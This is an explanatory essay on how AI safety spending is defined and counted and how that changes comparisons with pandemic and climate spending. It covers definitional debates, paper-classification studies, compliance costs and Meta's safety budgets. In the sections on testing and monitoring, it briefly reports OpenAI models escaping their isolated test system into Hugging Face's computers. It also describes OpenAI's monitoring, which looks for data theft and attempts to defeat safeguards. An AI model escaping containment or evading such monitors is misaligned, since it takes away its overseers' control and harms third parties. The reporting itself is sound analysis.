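# What counts as AI safety spending, and how the choice changes comparisons with pandemic and climate spending

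## The comparisons people make and the choices inside them

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Its work ranges from everyday tasks, such as stopping scammers from using a chatbot, to research on whether a future system might pursue aims its developers never intended. Charities, universities, governments and AI companies each pay for parts of it, and no single body tracks the total. Anyone who wants to know whether the world spends enough on it therefore has to estimate a yearly figure. Because a dollar amount means little by itself, people often compare it with spending on another danger, such as pandemics or climate change.

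AI safety spending usually looks small in these comparisons, but how small depends on what people choose to include in each total. An AI safety total might cover only research on preventing human extinction, or it might also include fraud detection and computer security. A pandemic total might cover only work on engineered viruses, or it might include all infectious-disease control.

### The Precipice and the ice cream

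A much-repeated comparison comes from *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about existential risks, meaning risks "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In the second chapter, Ord compares the tens of millions of dollars spent on reducing AI risk with the billions spent on making AI systems more capable. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's funders, puts his estimate of spending on AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

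In the same passage, Ord writes that the world spends more each year on ice cream than on "ensuring that the technologies we develop do not destroy us", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*. The ice cream figure is a market estimate of $60 billion for 2018 from the research firm IMARC Group. Ord gives no figure for the other side and concedes that an exact world total is hard to pin down. His claim holds as long as that total is below $60 billion, which is 1,200 times the top of his AI range and 6,000 times the bottom, so it allows for a great deal of spending on other dangerous technologies. The claim would be harder to defend if fossil fuels counted as one of those technologies and every wind farm counted as protection against them. Most wind farms would not qualify on Ord's definition, because he excludes harms that fall short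 of permanently destroying humanity's potential.

The wording of Ord's comparison has changed, which changes the spending it covers. NTI's *Risky Business* quotes him as saying at a seminar of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, that we spend less on "securing our long-term potential" than on ice cream. That wording includes asteroid defence, which the printed version leaves out because it has nothing to do with the technologies we develop. It arguably includes schools and basic science too.

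A few lines earlier, Ord points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than the cost of running an average McDonald's restaurant (about $2.8 million, based on the company's 2018 report). He uses this one institution's budget to illustrate neglect and doesn't suggest that it represents the world's spending on engineered pandemics. He also measures neglect by the number of studies, noting that scientists have published only two models since 1991 of what a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would do to the climate. Warming of more than 6°C gets very little research compared with the large effort to understand how the climate works.

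### Two later comparisons

In 2020, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, published a comparison of how effective altruists divide their resources among causes. Effective altruism is a movement, which Ord helped to start, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. 80,000 Hours drew on the grants database of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, to estimate that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. This is within Ord's range, but Ord was estimating spending by the whole world. 80,000 Hours was comparing the movement's spending on AI safety with its spending on other causes.

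*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, compares AI with Covid-19. Jones writes that during the pandemic the United States effectively "spent" (his quotation marks) about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, a year's economic output) to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) explains that the 4 percent is output the country lost to lockdowns and other public health measures, so it does not appear in any government budget.

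For AI, Jones estimates how much would be worth spending. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $86,000. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending one year's GDP comes to 5 percent of GDP a year, which Jones says could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. By the same measure, removing the whole Covid risk would have been worth about $30,000 per person, while the 4 percent of GDP lost was closer to $3,400 per person. Jones is therefore comparing income lost to Covid with spending that could be justified on AI, and neither figure is actual spending on AI safety.

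### What a comparison ratio is

A comparison ratio is annual spending on one risk divided by annual spending on another. The comparator is the risk that someone compares with AI. If the world spent $2 billion a year on a comparator and $50 million on AI safety, the ratio would be 40 to 1. Neither ice cream nor the money spent on making AI more capable is a comparator, because neither is a risk. People can still use both to give a small number some scale.

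Writers often state these ratios in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of a thousand. The ice cream market is a little over three orders of magnitude larger than the top of Ord's AI range and nearly four larger than the bottom. Online discussions often use the abbreviation "OOM". For example, the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* alleges a shortfall of more than a thousandfold.

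People cite such ratios partly because they suggest how much good the next dollar could do. If a serious problem has received little money, the cheapest and most useful work on it may still be unfunded, an idea known as neglectedness. Ord offers an economic explanation for why spending might be too low. Protection from existential risk benefits everyone on Earth, whoever pays for it, so governments have reason to wait for one another to act. Britain has less than 1 percent of the world's people, so if its government acted alone, it would bear the full cost and receive about a hundredth of the benefit. The share would be about a twentieth for the United States and only a fifth for China.

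A spending ratio leaves out the size of each risk and what the money achieves. A reader of the forum post made a version of this point in October 2025, writing that the $10 million value of a life seems inconsistent with charities that save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less.

### The choices inside every ratio

Comparing spending totals first requires deciding which harms the money must be aimed at. Ord sets a very high bar for existential catastrophe. A plague on the scale of the Black Death would not meet it, because European civilisation survived the loss of between 20 and 50 percent of Europe's people. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also limits its scope to risks from advanced AI, such as existential ones, and excludes money for work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. The charity evaluator GiveWell draws a comparable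 line for pandemics. It treats biosecurity as separate from ordinary global health because biosecurity deals with unlikely events that could have global effects, while ordinary global health deals with diseases that local and regional authorities routinely manage.

The comparisons also depend on which activities count. Research is the obvious candidate, but regulators, company security teams, content moderators and emergency services also reduce harm and can be expensive. Jones goes further for Covid by including lost economic activity, such as the meals a restaurant couldn't sell during a lockdown, which is a cost of fighting the disease but not a payment to anyone.

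Mixed-purpose AI work makes a system both safer and more capable or saleable. The funding overview credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and lists the method among companies' contributions to safety. The same method also helps make a chatbot that people will pay for. One way to handle such a project is to assign it an attribution share, the fraction of its cost counted as safety spending. At a share of 30 percent, a $100 million project adds $30 million to the total. Under the main-purpose rule, it adds the full $100 million if its main aim is preventing harm, and nothing otherwise. Pandemic and climate spending raise the same difficulty, since a hospital ward treats both pandemic patients and broken legs, and a wind farm both cuts emissions and sells electricity.

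Totals also differ in whose spending they count. A total might cover philanthropists, governments, companies or households, in one country or worldwide. Jones's 4 percent figure is for the United States. The funding overview focuses on effective altruist funds and the leading AI companies, and 80,000 Hours counted only effective altruists.

The last choices are the year and the accounting basis, meaning whether a figure counts money requested, promised or paid out. AI safety is a young field, and its budget can change a good deal between one estimate and the next. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the total at about $9 million for 2017, two years before the period that 80,000 Hours counted. The accounting basis can matter as much. The Biden administration once asked Congress for $88.2 billion in biosecurity funding over five years, or about $17.6 billion a year, so treating the total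 as an annual budget overstates it fivefold. The figure was also only a request, rather than a commitment (money a funder has promised, often for several years) or a disbursement (money a funder has paid out in a given year).

### Narrow, middle and wide counts

A count's boundary is the rule for which spending it includes. Boundaries can fall almost anywhere, but three are enough to show most of the variation.

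A narrow count includes only work whose main purpose is to prevent the risk in question from causing a global catastrophe. This is slightly broader than Ord's test, because humanity might recover from a global catastrophe. A middle count adds research, prevention and public oversight aimed at the risk's other serious harms. A wide count also adds routine operations that reduce harm, such as security, compliance, content moderation or emergency response. The table gives an example of what each count adds.

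| | AI | Pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | Research on keeping a highly capable system under human control | Work to stop the release of an engineered pathogen that could bring down civilisation | Research on how to avert warming of more than 6°C |
| Middle count adds | Studies of bias in hiring software | Vaccine research for an ordinary influenza pandemic | A regulator that enforces limits on power-station emissions |
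| Wide count adds | Staff who remove scams and illegal images from a chatbot service | Contact tracing during an outbreak | Flood rescue |

Narrow and wide counts of pandemic spending can differ greatly. *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, from the donor adviser Founders Pledge, notes that health security receives billions of dollars but that most government spending does not target the most extreme pandemic scenarios. A narrow count would therefore exclude most of the government money that a wide count includes.

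The choice of what to count as pandemic spending can reverse the direction of a comparison. The top of Ord's AI safety range, $50 million, is about 36 times the $1.4 million budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. It is only a fortieth of health security spending if we take that to be $2 billion, the lowest sum that the word "billions" allows. Neither is a fair match for Ord's figure, because the Convention's budget covers too little and the health security money covers ordinary outbreaks as well as catastrophic ones.

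A fair comparison requires a matched pair, meaning two totals with the same boundary, year, payers and accounting basis. Of the published comparisons, the one by 80,000 Hours comes closest, because it counts the same movement's money in every total. The ice cream comparison sets consumer purchases against spending meant for protection, and Jones compares an American loss that has already happened with spending that might be worthwhile. Even matched pairs can give quite different ratios for AI and pandemics, depending on whether the totals are narrow, middle or wide.

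## Which harms count: from human extinction to bias and fraud

Narrow and middle counts of AI safety spending cover different harms. Some researchers reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes, while others use it for any harm an AI system does, such as a lending program rejecting applicants because of their race. Either definition gives a workable boundary, but the totals can differ greatly.

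### Any harm, or only catastrophe

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad usage. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever their size. This includes studies of racial bias in face recognition as well as studies of whether an advanced system would try to seize power.

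The definition still excludes research on how AI could improve people's lives, and work whose main aim is justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed. Concentration of power is harder to classify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the topics that clearly belong, but they also place questions of power and legitimacy outside the field because such questions aren't naturally about reducing harm. A grant to study how AI might let one company corner an industry would presumably count, while a grant to study what right that company has to make rules for its users would not, though one project may well study both.

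Their main complaint is that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but often talk and act as though the field were only about catastrophic harm from future systems. They call this narrower view the Catastrophic Conception. It treats bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and private concentration of power as marginal to the field or outside it. Their evidence is mostly quotations. An influential research agenda from 2021 defined the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and Wikipedia's entry starts with a broad definition before adding that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. But these phrases describe priorities, and a field can prioritize catastrophes while still including other harms.

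Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for preferring the broad definition. First, it explains why the accepted parts of the field belong together, since most technical work uses models that exist today and doesn't depend on how grave the harm is. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Second, they expect the broad definition to lead to less harm, because funders and policymakers would judge each project on its merits. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would then lose out by arguing that it would still come first if it did the most good, though they suspect it wouldn't.

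They also reject the Engineering Conception, which defines AI safety by its methods and treats it as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. A count based on this definition would leave out some of the work most closely tied to extinction, including philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and proposals to license the training of very large models.

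### The case for counting only catastrophes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are looking for the best definition of a research field, which is a different problem from comparing budgets. Ord's comparison was about what humanity spends to avoid destroying itself, so money for fairer hiring software doesn't count toward it. Someone could accept the Safety Conception as an account of the field and still count only the part of it that bears on the risk being compared.

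Some people defend the narrow view by appealing to the severity of extinction. In *Whose Safety?*, a critical study of the field, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This argument is about how money should be spent, so it doesn't help measure past spending.

People who think extinction risks get too much attention also need a separate total for spending on them, because without one nobody can say how much money goes to those risks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe what they call the Distraction Argument, which holds that a focus on unlikely extinction risks draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised communities.

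Another defence of the narrow line is that research on catastrophic risk has its own methods. Silva and Oduro's study, which used language models to sort conference papers into AI safety, AI ethics and other work, gives this some support. About 38 percent of the safety papers analysed the inner workings of a model, compared with 2 percent of the ethics papers. About 1 percent of the safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5 percent of the ethics papers. Part of the first gap comes from the definition, because the study's rules assign most research on the inner workings of models to safety.

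Few safety papers are about subjects specific to catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers, of which only 28 were mainly about control (keeping an AI system in check even if it works against its overseers), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers want) made up 72 percent of the papers. All three are useful against small harms as well as large ones, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue. The argument from methods therefore works for only a small part of what people call safety research.

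This makes a narrow count hard to apply. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments on present-day models while only one presents the results as a lesson about future systems. Under the main-purpose rule, someone relying on stated aims would count the funding for that paper but not for the other, although the researchers did much the same work.

Silva and Oduro also argue, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, that anti-Black racism is itself catastrophic and that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who suffers the harm rather than on how severe it is. Someone making a narrow count can partly answer this objection by stating a threshold, such as a number of deaths within a given period, and applying it to pandemics too. Harms that build up slowly, such as poorer medical care for Black patients over many years, may still be excluded,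 and whoever makes the count should say so.

### Accidents, attacks and renamed institutes

Some researchers divide the field by cause instead of severity. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for resisting deliberate attacks on an AI system. They explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short code calculated from the message, lets the recipient detect errors caused by noise. It doesn't protect against a forger, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key.

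Under this definition, bias in a medical system and human extinction caused by a system with badly chosen goals are both safety problems. Stealing a model or poisoning its training data is a security problem. Fraud is harder to classify. A scammer who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards has attacked it, so this is a security problem. If the chatbot writes a convincing scam letter for anyone who asks, nobody has attacked it, but someone still intends harm. Lin and colleagues place misuse where safety and security overlap, so a budget that uses their distinction would need a rule for the overlap.

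The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an official review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Silva and Oduro describe this definition as wider than the one in AI companies' own safety policies. Most of those policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and contain no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and Nvidia's policy requires an independent ethics committee to review cases of unlawful discrimination at scale.

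Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 edition of the international report as an example of a broad use of "safety" because it includes deliberate misuse. Roytburg and Miller cite it as a narrow one, complaining that it concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. Both descriptions could be right, since a report can include many harms in its scope but devote most of its pages to a few. A funder's programme can likewise include many harms but put most of its money into a few, so its mission statement is a weak guide to its spending.

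In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with an emphasis on demonstrable risks such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity.

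The British remit therefore covers fraud but not bias, although neither is a global catastrophe. It is also wider than "security" in Lin and colleagues' sense, because it includes criminal use of AI as well as attacks on AI systems. A spending total compiled by searching for bodies with "AI safety" in their names would now miss both institutes.

### Sorting papers by a written definition

Roytburg and Miller applied a written definition to tens of thousands of research papers, and Silva and Oduro did the same with a different definition. Comparing their results shows how much the choice of definition matters.

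Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics or security. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, although two of the largest conferences had not yet published their 2025 proceedings. The researchers compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then gave the titles and abstracts to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether each paper's main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics.

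Their prompt defined safety as the technical challenge of making advanced systems robust, reliable and true to their intended purpose, and ethics as the societal, moral and philosophical implications of AI. It gave a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety, and a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms as an example of ethics. They told the model to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity and surveys that added nothing new to either field.

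The model kept 6,442 papers, which Roytburg and Miller then labeled by dividing each paper's safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. Papers with only safety matches were "pure" safety, those with only ethics matches were "pure" ethics, and the rest were mixed. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, about 2.8 percent of everything they collected, along with 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers.

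The keyword lists were too imprecise to use alone. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the lists caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. Two people then checked 120 of the language model's decisions; one agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, but 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, so the figure looks like the plain rate of agreement. These checks give good reason to trust the selection of papers, but less reason to trust the division into safety and ethics, because the safety list includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation".

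Silva and Oduro started from 69,290 papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used a language model to sort papers into four categories: AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability and explanation of ordinary systems, and general machine learning. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They deliberately took this narrow definition from company policies and research agendas to examine it. They state that the models did not learn from the data what counts as safety, and they call the definitions "our main design decision".

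To sort the papers, one model read every title and abstract, and was told to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. A second model read the 8,374 papers that passed and scored how central safety or ethics was to each. Silva and Oduro kept a paper if safety or ethics was its primary goal or equal to its other goals, which is slightly looser than the main-purpose rule. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety rose from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout.

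To test the labels, Silva and Oduro reran both stages on samples with a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98 percent of the decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. At the second stage they agreed on 85 percent, but kappa was only 0.46, so the number of confirmed papers is less certain than its growth. One person reviewed the 131 labels the models disagreed on and agreed with the original model on 96. That review couldn't catch papers that both models got wrong.

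In Silva and Oduro's collection of papers from ten conferences, the 28 papers on subjects specific to catastrophe make up 0.04 percent of the total. All the safety papers make up 3.1 percent, and safety and ethics together make up 9.2 percent. The choice of boundary therefore changes the count more than 200-fold. The smallest group is probably too strict as a narrow count, since some researchers work on interpretability or alignment training because they fear a catastrophe.

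Silva and Oduro also compared the labels on 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. Their model labeled as ethics 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller's project had called ethics. Of the 1,882 papers that the project had called safety, the model labeled only 27 percent as safety, 10 percent as ethics and the rest as reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness and other general reliability work, which Silva and Oduro's rules keep separate. The overall shares of 2.8 and 3.1 percent therefore describe largely different sets of papers, and their similarity does not confirm either figure.

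The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a broader definition and a much larger collection of articles. It counts research on ensuring that AI systems do what their makers intend "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use, including work on robustness, explainability, alignment and undesired bias. It usually leaves out policy research, most work on protecting privacy in machine learning, and indirect effects, such as the possibility that AI will destabilise governments. It also leaves out the use of AI against problems that already exist outside AI, so a bank's program for spotting stolen cards wouldn't count. Staff labelled articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier to apply the definition to the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO warns that the results are estimates.

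ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the number of AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, or about 2 percent of all AI research. The share now appears to be nearer 3 percent. For 2019 to 2024, ETO credits authors in the United States with 11,829 safety articles, or 21 percent of the world's total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It credits authors in China with 459,932 articles across all AI research, or 25 percent of the world's total, which implies about 1.84 million. Part of the increase may come from changes in measurement, because ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO had also improved its database and expanded its classification of research fields.

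### One paper under each definition

Suppose a paper reports that a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men, and describes a way of retraining the chatbot that narrows the gap. The table shows how each definition would classify the paper.

| Definition | Is the paper AI safety? | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception, from Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Yes, because it aims to reduce harm | Asking only what fair pay means, with no attempt to reduce harm |
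| Catastrophic Conception | No | Evidence that the same flaw could lead to a catastrophe |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, because the harm is unintended | An attacker who planted the bias on purpose, which would make it security |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, because the institute does not focus on bias | A link to crime or national security |
| Roytburg and Miller | Probably not, because "gender bias" is an ethics keyword | The word "validation" in the abstract, which would make it mixed |
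| Silva and Oduro | No, it is ethics | Presenting the work mainly as a test of a model's safeguards |
| ETO | Yes, because it concerns undesired bias | Discussing the theory of fairness alone |

Some of these answers depend on the authors' choice of words. The paper resembles both examples in Roytburg and Miller's prompt, since it makes a language model less harmful and also concerns gender bias in employment. Its label would therefore depend on the keywords in its abstract. Silva and Oduro report a real paper from 2025 that is just as hard to place. Its researchers found that alignment training itself harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem, although a safety technique had caused it.

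### Why shares of papers are not shares of money

Safety spending can't be calculated by multiplying safety's share of papers by a research budget, because papers differ enormously in cost and every count treats them as equal. In a field of 100 papers, three of them on safety, safety would take 24 percent of the money if its papers cost $1 million each and the others $100,000 each. If the costs were reversed, it would take 0.3 percent.

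Much spending also produces no papers. Regulators, security teams and content moderators rarely publish research, and companies keep some of their research private. ETO's totals omit non-public work and articles published only in Chinese, and ETO calls research output a "single, incomplete indicator" of activity in a technology. Silva and Oduro's count omits journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports. A share of AI research papers also can't be treated as a share of AI spending, because much of that spending goes on chips, data centres and products.

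Growth in papers is no better a guide to growth in spending. The number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count increased 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Applying that increase to Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020 would give between $380 million and $1.9 billion for 2025. The paper count is not evidence for either figure, since established researchers may have changed subject, universities may have paid for work that charities used to fund, or conferences may have accepted more papers on language models.

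## Which activities count: research, security, compliance and moderation

Estimates that cover the same harms can still have very different totals if they include different kinds of work. The largest sums come from work only loosely connected to AI, so including it changes the total far more than a better estimate of research spending would.

### Research and testing

Almost everyone would count alignment and interpretability research as AI safety spending. The money pays for researchers and the computing their experiments use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a company post from 18 August 2026, gives examples of this work, such as training models to be more honest about what they have done and improving reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, so that they catch unsafe behaviour more often. The company wrote that it was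 investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no amount.

Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million is a starting point, but it dates from 2020 and covers work on AI risk in general, which may include some policy work. Companies' spending on their own research is harder to estimate because they rarely publish how many staff and how much computing they assign to it. Some of this research also serves a commercial purpose, since customers want a model that does what they ask.

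Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon. The money pays for experts to design the tests, computing, and isolated systems where a model can attempt an attack without hurting anyone. The case for counting this work is strongest when a result changes what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI responded by monitoring everything Astra did with software tools, such as a web browser.

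A company can use the same tests to measure how good its product is at finding security flaws, which is useful if it plans to sell that skill. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models got out of their isolated system and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. If both the test and the clean-up counted as safety spending, the accident would raise the total.

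### Security

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Companies protect them with access controls, secure hardware and security staff. This spending has a good claim to count as AI safety spending, because a thief could undo much of the other safety work at once. But the weights are also among a company's most valuable property, and it would guard them from competitors even if the model were harmless. Few people would call spending for that purpose public safety spending.

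Some newer security work is meant to contain the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required stronger isolation for systems that run code written by a model. It also restricted internet access for riskier work and started using its own models to simulate attacks on these barriers. This work is easier to count as AI safety because the AI system is the danger. But the same firewall may block thieves and contain a model, and a company's accounts may record it as a single expense.

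OpenAI wrote that the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no figure on either. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Jones included lost output in his Covid figure, so a comparable figure for AI safety should also include the revenue that OpenAI lost or postponed because of the delay, which a count of payments would leave out.

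### Monitoring running models

OpenAI did give a number for its monitoring system, which begins with small detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and search the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

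OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference compute is the computing used to run a model, as opposed to adjusting it during training. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also covers all of Astra's tool use. The 20 percent therefore applies to only part of OpenAI's computing, and not to its budget.

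Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing. If monitored inference accounts for 5 percent of that, or $500 million, monitoring costs 20 percent of the $500 million, or $100 million. If monitored inference accounts for half, monitoring costs $1 billion. Someone who applied the headline 20 percent to all computing would get $2 billion in both cases. OpenAI did not disclose the share that it monitors, as The Next Web points out, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into dollars. OpenAI also cautioned that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

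A spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers. That makes it easier to treat as safety spending than the cost of a feature that customers buy. OpenAI has little reason other than safety to run detectors on every token of an internal experiment, so this spending would probably count in full under the main-purpose rule. Even though it is an operating cost, some of it might also belong in a narrow count if the aim is to stop a model from escaping human control.

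Growth in monitoring spending is hard to interpret. More capable models need more monitoring, so spending can rise because the danger has risen, even if nobody is safer. This applies to other safeguards too, but it is especially clear for monitoring, because its cost grows with every hour a model runs.

### Legal compliance and the AI Act

Compliance spending covers risk assessments, technical documents, testing, certification and the staff who organise them. The best-known estimates concern the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The Act bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those in critical infrastructure or education. The Commission published the proposal with a cost study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The study estimated compliance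 costs at 17 percent of AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *EU*.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, started from the Commission's assessment and calculated that the law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that required a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, checking and correcting a product.

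CEPS (2021) replied that setting up an entirely new system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400, so the critics who claimed €400,000 were probably using the same numbers. CEPS objected that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount, and that the requirement covers only providers of high-risk systems. An EU official quoted by Tech Monitor called the €400,000 claim false, saying that the critics had confused the Commission's impact assessment with a supporting study.

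The larger disagreement was about how many systems would be high-risk. Ben Mueller, who wrote the critics' study, makes this point in *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. If the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, compliance on €10 billion of AI investment would cost €1.7 billion if all of it went into high-risk systems and €170 million if a tenth did.

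Mueller included the cost of quality management systems in his total. Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems and including the cost would be "misleading". That is reasonable when estimating the burden of a new law, which should include only the costs the law adds, but a spending total needs a different rule. A medical software company that set up its quality system ten years ago may spend almost nothing extra because of the AI Act, but it still spends money running the system every year, and part of that money may prevent harm from AI. A company that pays lawyers to argue that its product isn't high-risk, however, adds to the cost of the law without making anyone safer.

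The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article critical of the Act, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put operating costs for an individual company at €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Spreading the CEPS set-up cost over five years and adding maintenance gives between €110,000 and €137,400 a year, less than half the German estimate. The two figures may cover different tasks, since CEPS priced only the quality management system.

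None of these figures records what companies have paid. The 2021 estimates were forecasts for a law that had not yet passed, and the critics' total depends on guesses about how many companies the law would affect. Compliance belongs in a wide count, but anyone who adds €10.9 billion for it should label that part as a forecast.

### Trust and safety at Meta

Trust and safety teams handle abuse, illegal content and harm to users on a live product. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has published some of the largest spending figures. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley on 19 May 2026, the company wrote that it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the last decade (Meta, 2026).

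Annual figures are more useful for a comparison ratio. When the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for its trust and safety budget, Meta (2024) reported about $5 billion for 2021, $6 billion for 2022 and $5 billion for 2023. The 2023 figure was just under 4 percent of that year's $134 billion revenue. These figures are for "safety and security", which may be broader than trust and safety. Meta counted content reviewers, systems engineers and security experts among the roughly 40,000 people doing this work. Wagner (2021) reported in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* that the headcount includes outside contractors who moderate content. If none of it went to technology, $5 billion would be about $125,000 per person.

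Senators also asked how much went towards fighting child sexual exploitation. Meta replied that it didn't divide its budget that way, because its tools and teams deal with several kinds of abuse. It also didn't separate harm involving AI from other harm, so outsiders can't work out how much of the $5 billion to include. Some of it surely qualifies, such as the cost of removing AI-generated scam adverts. But people can blackmail teenagers on Instagram without AI, and Meta would need moderators even if generative AI had never existed. Using AI to detect blackmail messages doesn't make the whole moderation operation AI safety either. ETO makes the same distinction in its count of research articles.

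Meta's cumulative totals are a poor guide to its annual spending. The company, then called Facebook, reported spending more than $13 billion between the 2016 US election and September 2021. Adding the amounts for 2022 and 2023 gives at least $24 billion by the end of 2023, which fits the "over $20 billion" that Zuckerberg gave the committee (*Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, 2024). Another $5 billion a year would have brought the total to $34 billion by the end of 2025. Meta's figure of "more than $30 billion" in May 2026 is compatible with that, but also with a sharp fall in spending after 2023. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada told members of Parliament that the company had invested more than $50 billion since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024). This was probably a mistake, since Meta gave a much lower minimum 19 months later.

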